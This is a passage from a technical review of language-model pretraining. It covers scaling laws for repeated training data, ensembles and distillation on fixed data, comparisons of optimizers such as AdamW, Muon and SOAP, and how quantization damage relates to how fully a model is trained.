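Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and the fitted constant R* sets how quickly the value falls. When R is much smaller than R*, D′ is close to U(1 + R), so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of U(1 + R*). Muennighoff and colleagues put D′ into the Chinchilla law in place of the number of training tokens. They similarly discounted parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text.

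Their runs also show that a model trained for one epoch can end far from the best loss its dataset allows. For 100 million unique tokens, the compute-optimal single-epoch model had about 7 million parameters and a loss of 8.10. The best run reached 3.72, with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs and about 7,000 times the compute. For 1.5 billion tokens, the corresponding losses were 4.36 and 2.86. Model size and repetition both contributed to these gains, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of repetition.

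Under the formula, extra epochs can never raise the loss, but several models trained on 100 million tokens had a higher loss at 200 epochs. Their loss then fell again with further training, a pattern known as double descent. Muennighoff and colleagues left most of these runs out of their fit because the formula can't represent them. More training may therefore still help after held-out loss starts to rise, although most later studies stop at 64 epochs or fewer and treat the first minimum as final.

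### What 200 million tokens can teach with unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) started from estimates that spending on pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year and the supply of web text by about 3%. They asked how low the loss could go if a developer had only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited compute.

The standard recipe soon stopped yielding gains, and its best held-out loss was 3.75. When a 300-million-parameter model made too many passes over the data, its held-out loss rose. Even after the researchers tuned the number of epochs for each model size, a tenfold increase in parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

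Much stronger weight decay removed this obstacle. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best values ranged from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest. With weight decay, learning rate and epochs tuned together, the loss fell steadily with model size, following

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent is close to 1, so doubling the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43. Kim and colleagues take 3.43 as the recipe's limiting loss, the value it would approach as the model grew without limit. This is the mirror image of the size-limited loss, which holds the model's size fixed and lets the data grow. The curve has three constants and only four model sizes behind it, so its close fit says little about its accuracy. When they repeated the runs with three random seeds, the estimated limits varied by at most 0.02.

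Kim and colleagues got a lower loss from an ensemble than from any single model. They trained several models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text, then averaged the models' scores for each possible next token. An ensemble of just three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43. To estimate the limit, they fitted a curve to the loss as the number of models grew, and did this for four model sizes. They then fitted another curve to those four limits as model size grew, which gave an estimated limit of 3.17.

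| Method, all with 200 million unique tokens | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best setting | 3.75 | Measured |
| One 300M model, strong weight decay | 3.57 | Measured |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| One 300M model distilled from eight | 3.36 | Measured |
| Eight 300M models averaged | 3.32 | Measured |
| Unlimited number of 300M models | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
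| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

To express the gain as an amount of text, they measured the standard recipe's best loss on datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve. The curve reaches a loss of 3.17 at about 1.03 billion tokens, 5.17 times the original dataset. That point lies within the measured range, so the uncertain part of the estimate is the 3.17, which was extrapolated to unlimited models. A real ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text as the ensemble used. A standard run therefore leaves much of the information in its dataset unused, even when it has reached its lowest loss before overfitting.

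They also continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. However, the model trained on the full dataset used settings from an earlier project. On the 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch size alone had raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%, so better tuning may explain some of the ensemble's advantage.

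### What distillation shows about one small model

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a single small model could hold what an ensemble had learned. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt, mixed this text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture, a form of distillation. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the parameters.

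The smaller model even beat the loss of 3.43 estimated for an ordinary single model of unlimited size. The lowest loss possible at its size must then be 3.36 or lower. The number of parameters therefore didn't limit the model that stopped at 3.57, which was still at least 0.21 nats above that minimum when further epochs could only make it worse.

Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher produced a better student of the same size. The student reached a loss close to 3.43 with no new human-written text. Kim and colleagues suggest, following earlier theory, that networks with different random starts learn different features of the same text, so a student can combine its teacher's features with those it would have found by itself. Mixing in the real text seems to matter, since training on generated text alone can degrade a model.

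### The 2026 dispute over the cost of repetition

In a formula based on effective data, repeats can only lose their value. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat them as useful and harmful at once. They first fitted the Chinchilla law to single-epoch runs, then used it to predict repeated runs as if every token were new. The actual losses were higher than predicted, and the excess grew with the number of repeats. They added it to the law as a penalty:

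L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

Repeated tokens still count in full in the data term. The penalty grows with more repeats, a larger model or less unique text, and eventually outweighs the gain, so the loss reaches a minimum and then rises. In their runs, with models of up to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 epochs, δ was about 1.7, so each further epoch did more harm than the one before.

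The published constants allow a comparison of both laws on the same run. Take a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. The size-limited loss is 1.838 + 0.656 = 2.494. After eight epochs the model has processed 1.6 billion tokens, and if all of them were new, the data term would add 0.578. The two laws correct this number in different ways:

- **Effective data.** With R* = 7.752 and seven repeats, D′ is 5.61 times the unique text, or 1.12 billion tokens. The data term becomes 0.673, and the predicted loss is 3.17.
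- **Additive penalty.** The data term stays at 0.578 and the penalty adds 0.135, so the predicted loss is 3.21.

| Epochs | All tokens new | Effective-data law | Additive-penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

The two laws predict nearly the same loss up to eight epochs. At 16 epochs their predictions differ by 0.32 nats, and only the additive law predicts that the last eight epochs didn't help. It puts the minimum loss at about eight epochs, where the model is 0.69 nats better than after one epoch but still 0.71 nats above the limit set by its size.

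On this set of runs, the additive law fits clearly better, explaining 99% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data law. But the advantage shrinks when the model overfits less. With weight decay at 1.0 instead of 0.1, the effective-data law explains 95%. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, δ was 1.04, so the penalty grew almost in proportion to the number of repeats. The evidence therefore supports an additive penalty more strongly than it supports faster-than-linear growth.

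Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, reached a similar view with a different method. They trained a matching run on fresh text for every repeated run, which let them measure the cost of repetition instead of inferring it from a fitted law. About a quarter of the repeated runs for which they could make the comparison ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. No effective-data law can reproduce that, because it never gives repeats a negative value. Across models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, the cost depended on

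z = R × N/U

with R again the number of repeats, and it grew as z^1.07, which is again nearly linear.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, set the number of epochs aside. They tuned it separately for every model and dataset, then fitted a law called SoftQ to the best losses:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

This law describes how low the minimum is but not when it occurs. As in the formula of Videau and colleagues, model size and data interact, so extra text helps large models more. SoftQ's typical error on the results of Kim and colleagues was 0.008 nats, against 0.040 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for the effective-data law. Its floor for an unlimited model with unlimited text is 0.31 nats, whereas Kim and colleagues estimated 1.89 to 1.96. The two projects used similar web text, so most of the difference must come from the formulas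 and the long extrapolation.

The choice of scaling law also affects how a developer should spend extra compute on a fixed dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs, and attribute the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues took from DeepMind's runs instead of their own. In Lovelace and colleagues' tests on 500 million tokens, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs reached a loss 0.14 nats lower than a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs with the same compute. In Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison on 25 billion tokens, the smaller of two models did slightly better, with a loss of 2.359 against 2.376. The best balance between parameters and epochs may well change with scale and training method.

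### Where the minimum falls

Several studies seemed to disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition, but Chai and Xiong showed that the answer depends on whether the experimenter fixes the total number of unique tokens or the number per parameter. When they trained models on the same 1 billion tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about four for one with 2 billion. When they gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the loss was lowest near four epochs for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A larger model therefore overfits sooner on the same dataset mainly because it has less unique text per parameter.

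The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text and its order. Code, which is more predictable than prose, could be repeated fewer times before the loss rose. After 16 epochs, the loss of a small model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte (about 0.11 nats per byte) above its minimum, while the loss of one trained on books had not begun to rise. Showing each portion of text many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats across the run.

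Even with the model, the text and its order fixed, the training recipe can move the minimum. These estimates are all for a model of 250 or 300 million parameters with 200 million unique tokens:

| Recipe | Epochs at the minimum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong, no weight decay | about 4 | Fitted formula |
| Lovelace and colleagues, weight decay 0.1 | about 8 | Fitted law |
| Lovelace and colleagues, weight decay 1.0 | about 13 | Fitted law |
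| Kim and colleagues, weight decay 1.6 | 16 | Search over settings |
| Kim and colleagues, member of a large ensemble, weight decay 0.8 | about 32 | Rule from smaller searches |

The recipes also differ in other ways, but the two from Lovelace and colleagues differ only in weight decay. Raising weight decay delays the minimum loss by about five epochs and lowers it by about 0.04 nats. In a single-epoch run, however, where overfitting is not a problem, the stronger weight decay gave a higher loss.

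The ensemble result is unusual because its members train past the point where each would perform best alone. Each member overfits differently, so averaging their outputs cancels much of the resulting error. The best time to stop training a network can therefore depend on how the developer plans to use it.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found a consequence of the additive law that Lovelace and colleagues had missed. On 100 million tokens, the law with its published constants predicts that the best achievable loss starts to rise at a fairly small compute budget. A developer could avoid that rise by not using the extra compute, so something in the recipe had to be wrong. Lovelace and colleagues had kept weight decay the same for every model size and number of epochs. In the searches by Baron and colleagues,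 the best weight decay increased with both model size and the number of epochs, and eight times as many epochs needed about four times as much weight decay.

Adjusting it this way lowered the loss, but single models still eventually got worse as compute grew. The loss kept falling over the whole range tested only when Baron and colleagues also spent compute on ensembles. With ensembles, it fell from 3.27 to below 3.20 as compute grew tenfold, while the older recipe never got below 3.35.

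Changing the training task can also delay overfitting. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, trained a 470-million-parameter model on a fixed total of 32 billion tokens, using smaller and smaller datasets repeated more and more times. With ordinary next-token prediction, the model began to overfit at around 32 repetitions. When part of the training instead had it fill in randomly hidden tokens, it resisted overfitting even at 128 repetitions. Xu and colleagues found that much of the advantage others had reported for models trained only on hidden tokens disappeared once the next-token models had strong weight decay. Hiding part of the input still gave a small gain beyond that from weight decay, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

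### How close frontier runs come to overfitting

Baron and colleagues describe a single epoch as typical for large language models. Muennighoff and colleagues mention an exception, Galactica, a family of scientific models with up to 120 billion parameters. Its developers trained it for 4.25 epochs, and its validation loss fell throughout. The number of epochs is harder to establish for most recent models, because published totals, such as Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, count the tokens processed without separating out repeats.

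Synthetic text, which accounts for much of K2-Horizon's pretraining data, also makes the epoch count ambiguous. If a model rewrites an article five times, the new versions contain different tokens but much of the same information, so training on the article and its rewrites counts as somewhere between one epoch and six. Kim and colleagues' distilled model learned more than ordinary repetition could have taught it, although all its generated text derived from the same 200 million tokens. Splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass can also help. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, this raised the loss slightly in runs of up to four epochs but lowered it by 0.15 bits per byte at 16.

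Suppose that Llama 3's text was all unique. The fitted formulas then give very different estimates of how many epochs would have brought each model to its overfitting minimum:

| Formula | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong | about 210 | about 29 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, penalty proportional to R × N/U | about 67 | about 4 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, full penalty | about 8 | about 1.2 |

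These formulas are all based on models with at most 2 billion parameters, so none of the numbers is a forecast. Still, they all put the 8B model's minimum many epochs after the first. Under the full penalty, the 405B model would start overfitting early in the second epoch, but that estimate is probably too low. The full penalty makes larger models overfit sooner even when their unique text grows in proportion. With its constants, the minimum in Chai and Xiong's runs with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter should have fallen from about 17 epochs to about 5 as the models grew, but it stayed near 4.

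Chai and Xiong's formula may err in the opposite direction from the full penalty and be too cautious for small models. It predicts that a 59-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens reaches its minimum loss at about 19 epochs, but that model's loss showed no clear upturn after 64. The 8B model had far more data for its size, at 1,875 tokens per parameter. It almost certainly stopped training well before overfitting, and the 405B model probably did too.

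A model can be many epochs from the minimum and still have little room to reduce its loss. With the Chinchilla constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, three more passes over the same text would lower the 8B model's loss by only about 0.013 nats, even if every repeated token helped as much as a new one. A large dataset moves the overfitting minimum further away, but also leaves less loss to remove before reaching it.

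Developers often repeat scarce or high-quality text more than the rest of a training mixture, so the mixture has no single epoch count. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied this case in more than 2,000 runs, including some that mixed a small amount of German text into a large supply of English. The German text could repeat 15 to 20 times before the loss on held-out German began to rise, because the fresh English text slowed overfitting. Larger models overfitted the German sooner but reached a lower loss before doing so. A frontier model's loss can therefore start rising on held-out text from one small, heavily repeated source while it is still falling on most other text.

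## What better optimizers gain at fixed size and data

Changing the optimizer, like repeating text, can help a model learn more from a fixed dataset. If a different optimizer reaches a lower held-out loss with the same architecture and tokens, the usual run had not found the best weights its data allowed. Headroom therefore has two parts. Optimization error is the gap between the loss a run reached and the lowest held-out loss any training method could have reached with that network and text. Data shortage is the gap that would remain even at that lowest loss, because the text holds too little evidence for everything a network of that size could learn.

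In a single pass over the data, each training step uses new text, so an ordinary loss curve can't separate the effect of more optimization from the effect of more data. Comparing optimizers at a fixed number of tokens holds the data constant, so a difference in loss must come from how the optimizers used it.

### From a gradient to an update

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in a steep direction and 1 in a flat one. Each step of plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η, which multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 100η in the steep direction and 1 − η in the flat one. The learning rate has to stay below 0.02 to keep the steep direction from diverging. At 0.01, the steep direction reaches its minimum in one step, but 37% of the distance in the flat direction remains after 100 steps.

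AdamW, the default optimizer for language models for most of the past decade, corrects this imbalance one parameter at a time. It keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, then moves the parameter by η × m/√v and applies weight decay. A parameter with a steady gradient of 10 and one with a steady gradient of 0.01 move equally far. The correction works less well when the steep direction is a combination of many parameters, since AdamW rescales each parameter separately.

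Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, so the layer's gradient is also a matrix. That matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a certain strength. Muon averages recent gradients, then keeps the patterns in the average but sets all their strengths to about 1, so a pattern of strength 0.1 gets as much of the update as one of strength 10. In symbols, it replaces the average M = UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ, which a few rounds of matrix multiplication can approximate. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, and DeepSeek used Muon for V4.

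Two related optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP, also track correlations among the rows and among the columns of past gradients. Shampoo uses these correlations to rescale the gradient matrix. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) explains that if Shampoo uses only the current gradient, its update is the same as Muon's. SOAP rotates the gradient into directions where the correlations nearly vanish, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates the result back.

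Newton's method, a second-order method, divides the gradient by the curvature. In the example, the gradient at distance x from the minimum is 100x in the steep direction and x in the flat one. Dividing by the curvatures, 100 and 1, gives x in both directions, so one step reaches the minimum. But a network with a billion parameters would need a curvature matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, and the step can go uphill where the curvature is negative. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids negative curvature by including only the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and ignoring the curvature of the network itself. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon are often described as approximations to this kind of method that take less computation.

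### Benchmarks against a well-tuned AdamW

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. They tuned each optimizer by varying one setting at a time over a grid, keeping a change only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeating until no change met that threshold. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and data, retuned the sensitive settings for six more, and extrapolated the settings to the largest models.

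Raising only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a speed-up as large as those claimed for many new optimizers. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, meaning that AdamW would have needed at most 1.4 times as many tokens, or steps at the same batch size, to reach the same loss. Optimizers that work on whole matrices, such as Muon and SOAP, beat all those that rescale each parameter separately. Muon did best with less text and SOAP with more.

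A second benchmark, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), ranked the optimizers differently. Its 2,900 runs took about 30,000 GPU hours and covered dense models of 124 to 720 million parameters and a 520-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The researchers tuned the optimizers near the compute-optimal training length and mostly reused those settings for longer runs. At 720 million parameters, the lowest losses came from AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which is designed to reduce the noise in the gradient. In small models trained on small batches, AdamW closed much of its gap with SOAP and Muon as the runs got longer.

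Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. The most carefully tuned runs in the other benchmark used batches of about 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while theirs used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favours optimizers that average out the noise.

Later work supports this explanation. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimizers at every batch size, with the training text fixed at about 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP was best for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012 nats. At 2 million it came third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. These gaps between good optimizers are small compared with the 0.88 nats of headroom that the Chinchilla refit gives for 1.7 billion tokens.

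### Does the advantage shrink in larger models?

In the benchmark of Wen, Hall and colleagues, the speed-up from Muon and SOAP over AdamW fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon's average score on ten downstream tests, 67.0%, was no better than AdamW's 67.2%. Their fitted curves predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute the shrinking speed-up in larger models to how researchers choose settings for models too large to tune directly. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for model width according to theory, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the speed-up quickly disappeared as models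 grew. They also note that small differences in loss can distort such comparisons, since a 2% difference can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated compute.

Some of the shrinkage seems avoidable. Normalisation layers make the loss nearly insensitive to the overall size of many weight matrices, so the effect of each step depends mostly on how far it turns the matrix. An add-on called Hyperball controls this directly by fixing the size of both the matrix and the update. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) got a speed-up from Muon of 20–30% with Hyperball at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% without it. The advantage grew in longer runs.

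*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) attributes the difference mostly to step size. In its main experiment, changing only the learning-rate schedule made each optimizer reproduce the other's dynamics. A developer might therefore get much of the gain without a new update rule, but the missed gain would still count as optimization error in the original run.

In the largest comparison, Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained dense models with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion total and 8 billion active parameters, on one to three trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP reached lower losses than AdamW. This is evidence against the forecast that the advantage disappears at 7 billion parameters, but it is not decisive, because the standard batch was 25 million tokens, a size at which AdamW tends to perform poorly. They also carried over learning rates by matching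 the typical size of the updates instead of tuning each optimizer, a shortcut that Qiu, Chen and colleagues consider incorrect.

### Converting a speed-up into nats

A speed-up counts tokens, and headroom is in nats. To connect them, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, gave every optimizer the same Chinchilla law but let each one multiply the effective model size and the effective number of tokens:

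L = E + A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β

The shared constants were fitted to AdamW, and the two multipliers were then found for each of four other optimizers, using more than 250 training runs on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The size multiplier ρ_N stayed between 0.95 and 1.02. The data multiplier ρ_D ranged from 1.16 for Shampoo on one family of models to 2.57 for SOAP on another. In this description, a better optimizer reduces the headroom term and barely changes the size term.

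An optimizer that has the same effect as training on s times as many tokens therefore removes a fraction 1 − s^(−β) of the headroom. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models that Wen, Hall and colleagues trained on 193 billion tokens, the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give AdamW a headroom of 0.155 nats. A speed-up of 1.1 removes 3.4% of that, or 0.005 nats. Wen, Hall and colleagues treated settings within 0.0064 nats of the best as practically equivalent, so the gain at this size is about as large as their tolerance for imperfect tuning.

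| Speed-up in tokens | Share of headroom removed | Gain at 193 billion tokens (nats) | Gain at 15 trillion tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, Wen, Hall and colleagues) | 3% | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 (highest in the same benchmark) | 12% | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| 2.57 (SOAP, Volkova and colleagues) | 29% | 0.045 | 0.009 |

The last column applies the speed-ups to the amount of text used to train Llama 3 8B, and shows that even a constant speed-up lowers the loss by fewer nats in a longer run.

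The conversion assumes that both optimizers have the same exponent and size-limited loss, and that a speed-up measured on small models lasts to the end of a much longer run. It also uses constants from DeepMind's text. A direct measurement suggests the conversion can be far off. When Wen, Dang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 nats below AdamW's. Under the same constants, that gap would require a speed-up of about 2.1 times, far more than the 20–30% they measured at 1.2 billion parameters. They chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so a poorly tuned baseline may explain part of the discrepancy. Larger models may also gain more from extra effective data than the additive law allows.

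### What full Gauss-Newton steps add

Existing optimizers only approximate the curvature, so a more exact method might show how much this limits them. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested this on models of 45 and 150 million parameters. At each step, they replaced the network with a linear approximation around its current weights and the loss with a quadratic one. They minimised the result with many small steps of Muon, which avoided computing the Gauss-Newton matrix itself, and then searched along the line from the current weights to the solution for the best point. They tuned the competing optimizers at every batch size, though less thoroughly for the larger model.

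With batches of 240 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, while SOAP took 292. Muon, also with very large batches, took about 16 times as many steps as Gauss-Newton. A version of Gauss-Newton that ignored how layers affect one another needed only 78 steps. But even the 54-step run used about 13 billion tokens, over four times the compute-optimal amount for this model.

At a fixed 3 billion tokens, the result depended on the batch size. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW ended above 4.4. With batches of up to 4 million, Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed about equally. AdamW with batches of 1.2 million reached 3.4, lower than Gauss-Newton's loss with batches of 120 million. The fivefold speed-up therefore reduces the number of consecutive steps, which affects how long training takes, but it isn't evidence that a normal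 run could reach the same loss with a fifth of the text.

Better curvature information helps less with small batches because their gradients are noisier. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, so in a flat direction it magnifies the gradient's random error along with the signal. Dang and colleagues proved that for some two-dimensional problems, the best-tuned gradient descent beats the best-tuned Newton's method when each batch holds one example, but does worse when each batch holds all the data.

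The Gauss-Newton experiment cannot show whether another optimizer could reach a lower loss than SOAP on the same text at ordinary batch sizes. Its inner loop runs Muon on an approximation of the loss, so Abreu and colleagues expected it to do no better than small-batch Muon on the true loss. Their results therefore leave open whether some other method could improve on small-batch Muon. They also tested only two small model sizes, so the advantage might shrink with scale.

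### Faster to the same place, or to a different one

If optimizers differed only in speed, a long enough AdamW run would reach the same loss as a Muon run. Fits to compute-optimal runs are compatible with this. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found nearly the same scaling exponent, about 0.05, for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, so the better optimizers lowered the whole loss curve without making it steeper.

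Results differ in a simplified model. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) trained only the last layer of a network with fixed random features. The exponent relating loss to model size was 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.12 for gradient descent. They interpret this as a change in the scaling law. But fitting a last layer is ordinary linear regression, where gradient descent should eventually reach practically the same solution as the exact method. Gradient descent ran for only 2,000 steps, so unfinished optimization could produce the same pattern. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect carries over to language models.

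More direct evidence comes from Wen, Dang and colleagues, who trained a 130-million-parameter model on 1 to 128 billion tokens, choosing the best learning rate each time, and fitted a curve to the losses. They estimated that with unlimited text the loss would fall to 3.065 nats for Muon with Hyperball and 3.079 for Muon with ordinary weight decay. If those estimates are right, the lowest loss a model of this size can reach depends on the optimizer. But a gap of 0.014 nats is small for an extrapolated limit, and fitting each optimizer separately gives unreliable estimates. When Volkova and colleagues did this, their estimates of the irreducible loss ranged from 1.80 to 2.11 nats, although the text was the same.

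Different optimizers can reach the same loss with different solutions. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that this should be expected, because a neural network's loss has many minima and the optimizer influences which one training finds. For example, the models that Watts and colleagues pretrained with a sharpness-aware method reached pretraining losses similar to those of standard models but forgot much less during fine-tuning.

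### How much of the headroom is optimization error

Comparing optimizers gives only a lower bound on optimization error. If AdamW ends at 3.00 nats and Muon at 2.98 on the same text, the best achievable loss is at most 2.98, so AdamW's error is at least 0.02. It could be much larger, because Muon may not have found the best weights either. Even if two optimizers reach the same loss, both may be above the best achievable loss. If their losses approach different limits, the difference, such as the 0.014 nats above, would be a gain on top of the headroom estimated from AdamW's own curve.

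Repeated passes over the data give a larger bound. Under the Chinchilla refit, four times as many fresh tokens would remove 40% of the headroom. Muennighoff and colleagues found that three more passes over the same text do nearly as well. If that holds here, close to 40% of the headroom after one pass is not due to a shortage of data, because the model can remove it without new text. For Llama 3 8B, that would be about 0.013 nats, more than any optimizer in the table gains. However, the estimate depends on a result from much smaller models. The extra passes also quadruple the training compute, whereas a better optimizer achieves its gain in one pass.

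Even repeating the training data leaves some avoidable error. Kim and colleagues' distilled model reached a loss 0.21 nats lower than the best ordinary model of its size, using the same human-written text.

How the rest divides is unknown, and the theories conflict. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the power law from data shortage. Volkova and colleagues derive a law of the same form without data shortage, from gradient descent with an exact gradient on a simple quadratic loss. In their model, flat directions take longest to learn, and a suitable spread of curvatures produces a power law in the number of steps. The model also predicts that once training reaches a finite network's flattest direction, the remaining error shrinks exponentially. None of the loss curves in Sardana and colleagues' long runs levelled off, so those runs give no sign of that final stage.

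## How much unused capacity trained models contain

Unused capacity is the part of a network that its predictions don't need, whereas headroom concerns the predictions themselves. Researchers look for unused capacity by damaging a trained model and measuring how much performance it loses, or by training a small model on more and more data until it can memorise no more. Rounding the weights tests for spare precision, deleting layers tests for spare computation, and memorisation experiments measure how much information the parameters can store. A model can have plenty of one kind of capacity to spare and little of another, and none of these measurements converts directly into nats of headroom.

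### Rounding the weights

Developers usually train language models with 16 bits per weight. They often quantize a finished model, rounding its weights to fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. Four bits allow 16 different values, and three bits allow eight. Rounding doesn't change the network's layers or operations, so a model that still performs well afterward had more precision than it needed, rather than more computation.

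Near a minimum, changing a weight by a small amount Δ raises the loss by about ½hΔ², where h is the curvature in that direction. Removing one bit of precision roughly doubles the spacing between allowed values, so it roughly quadruples the increase in loss. A model can therefore lose many bits with almost no effect and then degrade sharply over the next two or three.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They rounded the finished 16-bit models to various precisions and fitted the rise in loss with

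increase = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where D is training tokens, N is parameters, P is the number of bits left, and the other letters are positive constants. The exponents a and b came out similar, so the damage depends mainly on tokens per parameter. In the most overtrained models, with nearly 900 tokens per parameter, further pretraining lowered the loss before coarse rounding but raised it afterwards. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, which makes errors in them more costly.

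They also trained models at low precision from the start. A model with P-bit weights behaved like a smaller 16-bit model, with an effective size of N(1 − e^(−P/c)), where c is another constant. From these fits they estimated that 7 or 8 bits make the best use of training compute, so about half of the usual 16 bits do little to reduce the loss.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) goes further and proposes rounding damage as a gauge of how fully trained a model is. It covers more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 206 billion tokens. The fitted law is

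increase = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

Doubling the training text increases the damage from rounding by 44%, and rounding to three bits instead of four multiplies it by 4.9, close to the factor of four derived from calculus. By this law, rounding to four bits raises the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.2 nats after about 4.5 trillion training tokens, but a 405-billion-parameter model reaches that level of damage only after about 48 trillion. Llama 3 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so by this measure it would be far from fully trained.

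However, the damage from rounding doesn't measure headroom, because it can be far larger than any gain from further training. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same forecasts put the damage between 0.4 and 0.5 nats, more than ten times the headroom that the Chinchilla refit gives for Llama 3 8B.

The link with training length is also disputed. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured rounding damage at hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage rose early, stayed nearly constant for about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and then jumped when the learning rate decayed.

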